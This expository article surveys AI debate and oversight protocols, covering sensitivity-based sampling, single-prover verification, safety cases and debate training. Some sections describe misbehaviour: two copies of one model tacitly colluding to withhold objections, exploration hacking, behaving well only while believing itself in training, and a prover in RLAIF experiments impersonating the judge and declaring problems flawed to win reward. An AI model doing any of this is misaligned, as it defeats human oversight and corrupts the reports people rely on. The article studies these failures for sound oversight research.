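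The rule has to give the right answer whenever the sub-answers are right. If Alice could choose the 99 papers from a larger literature, she could leave out the unfavourable ones. All her sub-answers would then be true, and Bob would have no false one to find. Li and colleagues therefore require breakdowns that people can easily verify, and a debater who proposes an unacceptable one loses.

### Fractional block sensitivity

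Let f be the rule and z the list of Alice's answers. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to exactly those sub-claims reverses the result f(z). In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block.

One way to measure fragility is to count how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without overlapping. The 66 papers contain three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over, so this count, called block sensitivity, is 3. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, write it as an optimisation problem in which each block is either in or out. The fractional version lets a block count in part. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of at least 0, and the weights of the blocks that contain any one sub-claim i may add up to at most 1:

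fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every i.

In the example, every block of 17 yes answers gets the same weight. The 66 papers have room for 66 units in total, and each unit of block weight uses 17 of them, so the maximum total block weight is 66/17, or about 3.88. With two-thirds in favour, this maximum approaches 4, the value of ρ in the earlier majority example, as the number of papers grows.

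| Rule | Alice's answers | Fewest errors that reverse the result | Fractional block sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 99 | 99 yes | 50 | 1.98 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 yes | 17 | 3.88 |
| Majority of 99 | 65 yes | 16 | 4.06 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 yes | 1 | 50 |
| All n must be true | n yes | 1 | n |
| All n must be true | One no, the rest yes | 1 | 1 |

If ρ is 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. With 65 she loses in the first round, even if all 65 support the assumption.

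The last two rows use the same rule but have very different sensitivities. Alice has to vouch for all n clauses to argue that a contract is sound, and an error in any one of them would overturn her conclusion. To argue that it is unsound, she needs only one bad clause, which Bob is then certain to examine.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* already requires an honest argument to bound this measure. Its protocol requires the argument's breakdown to be ρ-stable, and the paper shows that this holds exactly when the breakdown's fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ. To see the connection, suppose Bob's estimate for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. Let w_B be the probability he gives to exactly the answers in B being wrong, divided by ε. These weights meet the constraints above, so he can make the main claim come out wrong with probability at most ε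 times the fractional block sensitivity.

### Where Bob's probabilities come from

The maximisation is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose optimum is the same number. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of at least 0 on each sub-claim instead of each block:

fbs_z(f) = min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) calls such a weighting a fractional hitting set, because it puts a total weight of at least 1 on every block. Bob picks sub-claim i, which has weight t_i, with probability p_i = t_i / Σ_j t_j.

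For the 66 papers, the best weighting gives each yes answer 1/17 and each no answer 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 yes answers, so its weight is at least 1. The weights again total 66/17, so Bob picks each supporting paper with probability 1/66 and never picks any of the other 33.

Sampling sub-claims evenly is not always best. Suppose the rule also requires that the agent's data be genuine, and Alice says that they are. An error about the data would be enough to reverse the result, so this sub-claim gets a weight of 1, while each supporting paper keeps its 1/17. The weights add up to 4.88, so Bob checks the data in about 20% of debates and any particular supporting paper in about 1.2%. If he sampled the 67 yes answers evenly, he would check the data in only 1.5% of debates. Li and colleagues point out that the "robust" computations of Chen and colleagues, which tolerate any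 small fraction of wrong answers, are a special case in which sampling evenly works.

Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* introduced the idea of checking a claimed list of answers at random. Its randomised verifier always accepts a correct list, and it rejects with probability at least one half if the true answers would give a different result. The number of answers it must look up equals the fractional block sensitivity, up to a constant factor. In the example, three random look-ups among the 66 papers are enough, whereas being certain that the majority is real would require confirming 50.

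### Why an honest Alice wins and a false answer is at risk

The completeness theorem covers a question x for which some tree of sub-claims has a sensitivity of at most ρ at every branching. If Alice can produce the tree and correctly answer every sub-claim she lists, she wins every debate, because her answers agree with the rule, pass Bob's check, and match the person's answer to whichever question the debate ends on. If she needs time T_D to break up a claim and time T to answer one, a debate takes her on the order of d(T_D + qT) steps.

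In the protocol as printed, Bob carries out the sensitivity check himself, and the linear program protects the verifier against a false objection. To object, Bob can list sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ, and the verifier can apply the rule to each block and add up the weights. Bob never needs more than q blocks. For example, against a claim that 50 of 99 papers are in favour, he lists each of the 50 as its own block with weight 1. If the true sensitivity is at most ρ, no such list exists. A dishonest Bob can also ignore the prescribed probabilities, but this doesn't help him when every answer he could challenge is true.

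Soundness says that if Alice's answer to x is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever she does. The proof follows the false answer down the tree:

1. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and she has passed both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly.
2. Correcting the answers in B would make the rule give the right answer to the current claim, which differs from hers. So B is a sensitive block.
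3. By the constraints of the dual, the weights in B add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because she passed the check. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, her answer to the next claim is false too, and the argument repeats.

After d rounds, the probability that the prover's answer is still false, or that she has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d. If her answer is still false, a person then judges the last question and disagrees with her.

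### Thousands of runs instead of billions of leaves

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a lying Alice loses a single debate with probability at least 1/1,024. The verifier can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. After 4,714 runs, the chance of missing a lie is at most (1 − 1/1,024)^4,714, which is just under 1%. This holds even if Alice learns from earlier runs, because Bob makes new random choices each time. By comparison, if every claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion.

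Each run requires one human judgement. If a judgement takes five minutes, 4,700 runs take nearly 400 hours of human time, which is possible for an important question but not for every example in a training set. Alice also has to answer 495 sub-claims per run, about 2.3 million in all.

The theorem makes no allowance for occasional errors by Alice. Suppose her main claim is true, but she wrongly predicts what people will say about one in a thousand of the final questions. If these errors are independent, she has a 99% chance of losing at least one of the 4,714 runs. Counting her losses would not distinguish her from a liar who is caught at the minimum rate, because both would lose between four and five runs on average. The rule at each branching allows for errors in the sub-claims, but Alice loses a run for any error Bob happens to reach, even one that would not have changed the conclusion.

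### A guarantee for each question

Soundness in the prover-estimator protocol holds only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, the only randomness is in Bob's choices, so a false answer has the same minimum risk of being caught whichever contract it is about.

In its July 2026 version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* conjectured that an average-case analysis was necessary and left a proof of this as an open problem. Four of its six authors then wrote the October paper, which changed the information Bob has to supply. The earlier proof could construct his estimates only for a fixed Alice and a fixed distribution of questions. In the new protocol, Alice commits to an answer for every sub-claim before Bob chooses, and he needs to know only how her conclusion depends on those answers.

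In the factoring example, Alice claims that a large number N is prime because none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. Her argument has a sensitivity of 1,000, so she loses in the first round without anyone having to look for a factor. An honest Alice whose only argument is this fragile also loses.

### In what sense honesty is dominant

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that no other strategy would earn more, whatever the opponent does. The earlier protocol had only a Stackelberg equilibrium. The description is exact for Alice, because she wins every debate if she has a suitable tree for the correct answer.

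Bob's prescribed strategy is only approximately the best, and only over many runs. Suppose a lying Alice always puts her 17 false answers on the first 17 papers. Bob would find a false answer every time by always picking the first paper, but he finds one only 26% of the time with the prescribed strategy. The prescribed strategy is the safe choice when he cannot predict Alice. After 4,714 runs, Bob beats every lying Alice with it with probability at least 99%, so no alternative can raise that probability by more than one percentage point.

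In single debates with ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice wins 100% of the time, but a dishonest Alice may win up to 99.9% of the time. Training that rewards the outcome of single debates therefore gives honesty only a tiny advantage, even though honesty is the dominant strategy.

### What Bob has to compute

Bob's linear program can be enormous. Its dual form has only q unknowns, but it has one constraint for every sensitive block, and 99 sub-claims have more than 6 × 10²⁹ subsets. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the program needs constraints only for the minimal blocks, which contain no smaller sensitive block. With 66 papers in favour, there are still about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ minimal blocks, each a group of 17 papers.

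For a majority vote, Bob can ignore the list, because the 66 papers are interchangeable and a single division gives the best weights. Other rules may have no such shortcut. If the rule could be any logical formula, even finding out whether a sensitive block exists would be as hard as the satisfiability problem, because when Alice's answers make the formula false, a sensitive block exists exactly when some other set of answers makes it true.

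Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable but give no running time for this step. They assume that the rule is simple and that everyone agrees on it in advance. The soundness proof works with any weights that meet the constraints and add up to at most ρ, even if they aren't the best ones. A designer who sticks to majorities and similar rules could work out a formula for the weights beforehand. For such rules, the bound on Bob's size is much smaller than in the earlier protocol, where it grew exponentially with q.

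Bob also needs no knowledge of the subject, because he doesn't have to decide which of Alice's answers are wrong, unlike in the 2018 game and in cross-examination. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses the general fact that a verifier can turn a debate into a single-prover proof by running the honest opponent itself. This would usually defeat the purpose of the debate, because the opponent does a lot of computation. Here the opponent follows a simple rule, so the verifier only has to run a short program with a source of random numbers.

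### Why sampling cannot be much cheaper

Li and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing questions can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker. This assumes that Bob is honest and helpful, which makes the result stronger. The checker sees the entire tree, can talk to Alice, and may ask the human-judgement oracle m questions, choosing each based on earlier answers. If every branching has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers, then another possible set of human answers reverses the main conclusion but changes the probability that the checker accepts by at most m/ρ^d.

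In the simplest case, a conclusion holds only if 1,000 sub-claims are all true. If a checker looks up m of them, at least one sub-claim has at most an m/1,000 chance of being looked up. If that one were false and m were small, the checker would probably miss the error.

For a general tree, let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the main conclusion with respect to all the leaves, and draw a sensitive block at random in proportion to the optimal weights w_B. Any given leaf belongs to the drawn block with probability at most 1/R. On average, the block receives at most a 1/R share of the checker's questions, so some block receives no more than that. Reversing the answers in that block changes the conclusion, and the checker can notice only by asking about one of them. R is at least ρ^d because sensitivities multiply from one level to the next. Gilmer and colleagues had studied this behaviour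 for composed functions, and Li and colleagues note that this earlier theory gives the same scale.

A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and an error of 1%, the minimum is 1,004, so the protocol's 4,714 runs are less than five times the minimum. For a million-step computation that the provers repeatedly halve, the bound is about 2²⁰ questions, roughly one per step, so sampling saves nothing.

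The bound applies to each tree separately, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. If Alice can find another tree with lower sensitivity, fewer questions are enough. The bound is also on the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask, so it does not set a minimum for human time. In doubly-efficient debate, a person answers one question because Bob has already gone through the whole argument, which would take him on the order of q^d steps on this tree.

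### What would have to be different

The proof assumes that all the leaf questions are distinct, because if every leaf under an AND were the same question, one answer would settle them all. The proof also treats human judgement as a black box, so that the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. Real questions are often related. For example, if 40 studies rely on the same exam, a person who finds the exam faulty has learned something about all 40, and a protocol with information about that connection could use it.

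Chen and colleagues' verifier uses such structure. It needs only one query if a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers and a cheating prover has limited computing power. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so a lie about one value makes almost all the other values wrong too. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has a polynomial that describes human judgement. Li and colleagues find it implausible that such methods will extend to it, since one would essentially have to "read the code" behind a person's opinions.

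Chiesa and colleagues change the oracle instead. Whoever answers a question attaches a digital signature that nobody else can forge. Alice collects the signed answers and proves that they support her conclusion, and the verifier checks this proof without querying the oracle. This works well for laboratory measurements or database entries. When the answers depend on human judgement, the verifier no longer has to obtain them, but people still have to answer and sign every question used in the computation.

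Li and colleagues mention another possibility, which leaves human judgement unchanged. Bob is as capable as Alice, but their protocol does not use this. A better protocol might let him exploit the limits on what she can compute, but they do not have one.

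## When neither prover can be assumed honest

Debate's guarantees no longer hold if the prover with the correct answer doesn't follow its strategy. The transcript may then not be valid for the input, and the definitions allow any verdict.

How far two dishonest provers can mislead a verifier depends on what the verifier checks. In the two-bit game for AND, they can cause an error only on inputs 01 and 10. In the circuit protocol, two cooperating provers can choose the verdict on any input. If Bob never objects, Alice, who argues for 0, can write 0 for all of a million gates and win whatever the circuit computes. They can also produce a false 1 if Alice writes 1 for the final gate and Bob names that gate.

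The verifier outputs the same wrong answer even if Bob isn't malicious but fails to notice Alice's error.

### Two copies of one model

Running two copies of the same model is the simplest way to get two equally capable provers, but the copies share their mistakes. Suppose the model has learned a false rule about how courts read a certain kind of clause. If a contract contains a faulty clause of that kind, the copy with the honest role should point it out, but neither copy can detect the fault.

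Protocols that check only disagreements are especially vulnerable to shared mistakes. In the protein example from Canetti and colleagues' *Refereed Learning*, the learner runs an experiment only if the two provers report different values. If both report the same false values, the learner accepts them without running any experiments. Similarly, if two companies return the same wrong result to a client that uses Verde, the client has no dispute to investigate.

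Copies may also share interests. The reward for winning sets them against each other only if training has made the model pursue that reward. If the model instead pursues some goal that a false verdict would serve, both copies have that goal. They may be able to coordinate without communicating, since each can work out what an identical program would do with the same input. For example, both could follow a rule of never objecting to contracts from a particular company. The protocols of Kol and Raz forbid communication between the provers, but this would not prevent such coordination.

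Canetti and colleagues suggest that incentives could replace the assumption of honesty. A prover would receive a large reward if the learner adopts its proposal and the prover exposes an inconsistency in its opponent's claims. It would receive a harsh penalty if its opponent exposes an inconsistency in its own claims. Both provers would then have reason to offer the best model they can and to avoid any contradiction that the other could demonstrate. The suggestion is a footnote remark, not a theorem, and doesn't cover provers that share a goal.

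The scoring rule also affects how accurate a prover tries to make its model. If the learner can't distinguish two models whose error rates differ by one percentage point or less, a prover has little reason to reduce its model's error rate below 1%, because the learner will already choose that model at least half the time. If the learner can compare the ratio of the two error rates, a prover that can reach zero error has a reason to do so.

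### At least one honest server

Work on outsourced computing states the honesty assumption explicitly. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) assumes only that at least one of the client's servers is honest.

Adding servers makes it safer to assume that at least one is honest, if the servers fail independently. If five companies each run a server and each independently has a 10% chance of cheating, all five cheat in one case in 100,000. But if five copies of one model all fail on the same 10% of questions, the client is no better off than with one copy. Models from different developers might have fewer failures in common, but they might also differ in ability, and an honest prover that is much weaker than its opponent may be unable to find the opponent's errors.

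### Why single-prover proofs break down

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen and colleagues, July 2026) removes the second prover. Shamir's theorem already allows this for computations without an oracle, and its proof shows why an oracle is an obstacle.

The proof turns logic into algebra by replacing "x AND y" with the product xy, and "x OR y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions agree with the logical ones when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers. If x is 3 and y is 5, for example, "x AND y" becomes 15. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points of a finite field, a finite number system with addition, multiplication and division. A false claim almost always fails these tests. At the end, the verifier has to evaluate the original formula at random points itself.

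This last step makes no sense if the formula includes a question to a person. The question might be a string of zeros and ones that encodes a clause of a contract. A person can judge that clause, but a string with a 3 as its first bit doesn't encode any clause to judge. The proof therefore doesn't relativize, meaning that it doesn't carry over to arbitrary oracles.

No other technique can solve the problem in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this for a random oracle, which gives an independent random answer to each query. For any t, some t-step computation forces the verifier to make a number of queries proportional to t. Allowing interaction, lengthening the proof or assuming that cheating provers have limited computing power doesn't remove this requirement.

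For example, suppose the correct output is yes exactly when an odd number of 1,000 oracle answers are yes. On an input where the true output is no, a cheating prover picks one of the 1,000 questions at random, claims the opposite answer to it, and otherwise behaves exactly as the honest prover would. Unless the verifier happens to query the altered answer, it sees what looks like an honest proof of a true claim.

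With m queries, the verifier does so with probability at most m/1,000. If it accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3, it accepts this false one with probability at least 2/3 − m/1,000, averaged over the random answers. Reducing that bound to 1/3 takes at least 334 queries. Limiting the provers' computing power doesn't help, because the cheating prover does hardly any more work than the honest one.

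Barbara and colleagues prove a second limit. For computations in which the prover must supply a solution that the verifier can't easily find, the prover's messages can't be much shorter than t bits in total, even if the verifier makes many queries.

Human judgement is not a random oracle, and many computations depend less on each individual answer. The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation and every oracle, but not methods that exploit structure in the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues give protocols that exploit each kind of structure.

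### Spot-checking a robust computation

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Chen and colleagues require this on every input. If a changed answer alters the computation's later queries, the new queries and their true answers don't count as further changes.

Suppose an AI system answers a question that would require a million human judgements, and the computation is 1%-robust. If the system's output is false, more than 10,000 of the answers behind it must be false too. The verifier can look for them as follows:

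1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the whole list.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this hash, and that the computation outputs yes with the answers on that list.
4. The verifier picks random positions on the list. The prover reveals the question and answer at each one and proves that they match the hash.
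5. The verifier puts these questions to people and rejects the output if any answer differs.

The hash in step 2 commits the prover to its answers. Without it, the prover could wait to see which positions the verifier picked, answer those questions truthfully and put its lies elsewhere. Step 3 is necessary because a list of entirely true answers might lead to a different output, and the verifier never reads the whole list.

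If 1% of the answers are false, n independent random checks all miss them with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 1% at n = 459, whether the list has a million entries or a billion. At five minutes per question, 459 checks take about 38 hours of human time. The protocol as written makes only 2/ε checks, or 200 in this example, so it misses the false answers about 13% of the time, though repeating it reduces this risk.

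As in the protocol by Li and colleagues, an honest prover can fail because it occasionally mispredicts people. If it is wrong about one answer in 1,000, it fails at least one of the 459 checks about 37% of the time. A designer could fix this by, for example, running 1,500 checks and allowing up to six mismatches. This prover would then fail less than 1% of the time, and a list with 1% false answers would pass less than 1% of the time.

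### Cheating provers with unlimited computing power

The hash is safe only if the prover has limited computing power. A prover with unlimited power could find a second list with the same hash and use whichever list suited the verifier's questions. A protocol that relies on this limit has computational soundness. A protocol has statistical soundness if even a prover with unlimited power has only a small chance of cheating successfully.

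Chen and colleagues also give statistically sound protocols for robust computations. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the input determines all the questions, so only one list of questions is entirely correct. The verifier picks positions in the list, asks the oracle for the answers there, and requires a proof that the questions are correct. The prover doesn't need to commit to anything beforehand.

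If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover has more room to cheat. It could consider many ways of altering a few early answers and choose the one that leads to the most convenient later questions. To prevent this, the protocol requires the prover to begin by sending a checksum for each level of questions. Of all the lists close to a given one, at most one matches the checksum, so the prover can't change its choice later.

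The table lists the resources each protocol requires, leaving out logarithmic factors in the second row. The error is at most 2^(−σ), d is the number of levels of questions, and "limited" means that a cheating prover must run in polynomial time.

| What the protocol assumes | Cheating prover's power | Oracle queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | Unlimited | O(σ/ε) |
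| Robust computation, d levels of questions | Unlimited | About σd/ε |
| Robust computation, d levels of questions | Limited | O(1/ε) |
| Low-degree oracle, any computation | Limited | 1 |

Statistical soundness also makes the verifier's computer run longer, by an amount that grows with the number of wrong answers robustness allows (10,000 in the example with a million judgements). The cryptographic protocol avoids this extra computation and needs only a constant number of rounds.

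### Oracles that are polynomials

The last protocol in the table works even if the output depends on every answer, but it requires a low-degree polynomial that describes the oracle. Barbara and colleagues explain that their impossibility proof doesn't carry over to such oracles because it relies on two oracles that differ in only a few places, while two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

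The prover makes a polynomial G that lists the computation's questions to the oracle, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It makes a second polynomial F for the answers, with F(z) equal to the oracle's value at G(z) for every z in the field. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation outputs yes with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that its value at G(u) is F(u).

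If the prover lied about any answer, F differs from the true polynomial. For a computation with a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, the two agree at no more than a billion points. In a field of 2^128 elements, the chance that a random point is one of them is about 3 in 10^30.

That single query can take a lot of computation to answer, because the oracle has to give a value at a random point of the field rather than answer an ordinary question. For a database, this generally means going through all the entries. Kol and Raz point out that a verifier who knows an input can compute the value in time almost proportional to the input's length. For something as large as the web, the verifier would need someone it trusts to do the computation.

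### Structure in place of an honest opponent

The robust protocols don't help with the example that opens Chen and colleagues' paper, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 clauses, a single changed answer reverses the verdict, so ε must be below 1/1,000. The protocol would then make more than 2,000 checks, while the verifier could instead have people read all 1,000 clauses. Debate needs one query here if an honest opponent finds the bad clause.

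Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces random human error but doesn't make the contract robust. If 101 people judge each clause, the computation has 101,000 answers, and a cheating prover can reverse the verdict by changing 51 of them. That is about 0.05% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each clause. The redundancy would have to spread the influence of each clause over a large share of all the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a formal model.

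Their verifier also assumes robustness. If that assumption is wrong and one answer in a million decides the output, the verifier has less than a 0.05% chance of finding a lie about that answer in 459 checks. The protocol by Li and colleagues guards against this with Bob's sensitivity check.

The two approaches measure fragility in related ways. Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/ε. This follows from giving each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Any set of changes that reverses the output involves more than εℓ answers, so its total weight is more than 1, as the definition requires. The weights of all ℓ answers add up to 1/ε, which is 100 for a 1%-robust computation.

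A computation can have low fractional block sensitivity without being robust. In the earlier example with 99 papers and one sub-claim about whether the data are genuine, that sub-claim alone can reverse the result, so the computation is not even 1%-robust. A verifier that checked answers evenly would have to check nearly all 100. But the fractional block sensitivity is only 4.88, and 21 checks chosen with Bob's uneven probabilities catch a false conclusion with 99% probability. The verifier can make Bob's choices itself, so that protocol doesn't need an honest second AI system either.

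A single-prover proof still depends on the people who answer the verifier's questions. Suppose a conclusion would survive errors in 1% of the answers, but people already get about 0.6% wrong and nobody knows which ones, as in the model of human error that Irving uses. The prover then only has to lie about another 0.4% to endanger the conclusion. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of those lies, the verifier needs 1,149 checks, compared with 459 if people made no errors.

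The verifier must also have a complete description of the computation, even if it can't do the computation itself. Chen and colleagues say that tasks people can't fully describe remain an open problem, and they have not yet tested which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

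## Whether training produces an honest prover

The theorems guarantee that the prover with the correct answer has a winning strategy, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. Irving and colleagues proposed finding it through self-play, in which one model plays both sides of the debate and learns from the results. When OpenAI announced the idea in 2018, it compared the method to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself.

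The argument that self-play leads to honest answers has three steps:

1. On every question, a debater who gives the correct answer can beat an opponent who gives a false one more than half the time.
2. Training continues until the debaters reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy.
3. Two copies of one model in symmetrical roles each earn half the total reward at equilibrium. If one of them gave a false answer, the other could give the correct one and earn more than half. So at equilibrium both give correct answers.

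The third step follows from the first two, but the first depends on the judge and the second depends on the training process. Suppose Alice's false answers win because Bob has never tried the objection that would expose them. Bob gets no reward for an objection he never makes, and Alice has no reason to change, so training can stall while both play badly.

### What else a developer would have to show

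A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

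1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, developers can observe that further training brings little improvement. But training may have stalled, as with Alice and Bob, or the model may be "exploration hacking", avoiding a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Developers therefore need evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One suggested test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her to see whether her reward falls. UK AISI calls the lack of a robust method a major gap.

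The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. It also requires human judges without large systematic errors, though random errors should average out over training. Finally, the full argument behind the debate must lead to the truth. This can fail if a debater changes the sense of a word between sub-claims, because people who judge each sub-claim separately may not notice.

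The third claim depends on continued training, because the agent may face new kinds of questions or may behave well only while it believes it is in training. The developers therefore keep running debates about its answers and actions and training it on the results.

The fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where harm requires many bad actions. If the agent takes 10,000 actions with an expected error rate of at most 0.1%, it makes at most ten errors on average. If sabotage requires 1,000 bad actions, the probability of sabotage is then at most 1%, even if the agent coordinates its errors. The argument fails where a single bad action could be disastrous. UK AISI concedes that the overall case "isn't that strong with current techniques".

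### When the best strategy is to tell the truth

Even perfect training can produce false answers if the judge weighs arguments badly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play leads only to correct answers. They study a simple model called feature debate, which describes the world as a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of a function f of these features, also between 0 and 1.

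Both debaters know every feature. They choose answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing features, N each. They never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise the lie. The judge's final belief f̂ is the expected value of f given the revealed features, and the first debater's payoff is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

The second debater's payoff is the negative of this, so each wants the judge's belief to end up close to its own answer.

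If f depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. Kovařík and Carey show that with N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case and one half on average. They also describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Some questions in feature debate are unfair to one side. The judge ignores that debaters choose their evidence strategically. Suppose a contract is sound only if all 20 of its clauses are, and the judge initially gives each clause an even chance of being sound. In a ten-round debate, the honest debater reveals ten sound clauses while its opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the chance that the other ten clauses are all sound at 1 in 1,024, and wrongly concludes that the contract is almost certainly unsound. The earlier game for AND avoids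 this error by making the opponent name an unsound clause.

Other questions produce unstable debates. One example is a question whose answer depends on whether an odd number of features equal 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every relevant feature. If most features are 0, the judge keeps assuming that no more 1s will appear, and each new 1 swings the belief from nearly 0 to nearly 1 or back, so whoever speaks last can win.

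A dishonest debater can also distract the judge by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater has to spend one or more rounds explaining the problem away, and may run out of rounds before getting to the main question.

Reversing the speaking order can expose some of these failures. If the optimal answers cover an interval of length δ, the last speaker can gain up to δ, and the worst error under optimal play is at least δ/2. A large effect of speaking order is therefore a warning sign, but the lack of one doesn't rule out error. In the contract example, the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion whoever speaks first.

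Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each argument then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so both debaters use their strongest arguments and the order doesn't matter. Suppose the odds start even, the arguments in favour multiply them by 8, 4 and 2, and the arguments against divide them by 4, 2 and 2. If the debate ends after one argument from each side, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. All six arguments would make them 4 to 1, or 80%, and the error comes entirely from the four arguments the debaters had no time to make.

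Kovařík and Carey also prove a bound for debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the i-th feature can change f by at most L/2^i, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For L = 1 and 100 rounds, the bound is about 0.001.

### Training against an AI judge

In the language-model debates of 2023 and 2024, an "honest" debater was one to whom the experimenters had assigned the correct answer. Many of these debates used a task, described in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge sees only the quotes they choose. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped judges more than consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with language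 models on tasks where the judge lacked information, and Kenton and colleagues got mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters through self-play, and judge accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training for consultancy brought no such gain.

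Recent experiments let the trained model choose its own answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A model trained this way tends to learn to do what the judge mistakenly rewards, which is known as reward hacking.

The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the debate version, the trained model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share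 r of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r.

The first comparison run had no Bob. In the second, a program rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answer | 77.3% |

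Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than that of the judge alone. They note that this figure is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

The difference after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with Bob her accuracy stayed close to its peak. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

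### What the provers learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in comments within her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward depended only on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

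When Alice is right, Bob has the dishonest role, so the theorems allow him to quibble. The harder requirement is that Bob can win when Alice is wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained him separately, using known answers. He learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of them. A prover may therefore know the truth and still have no winning strategy against this judge, contrary to the first step of the self-play argument.

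The judging rule adds to the difficulty because the verdict depends on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if her reasoning contains an error. In cross-examination, one wrong step settles the debate, but here the judge may still have to solve the problem itself after Bob finds a flaw.

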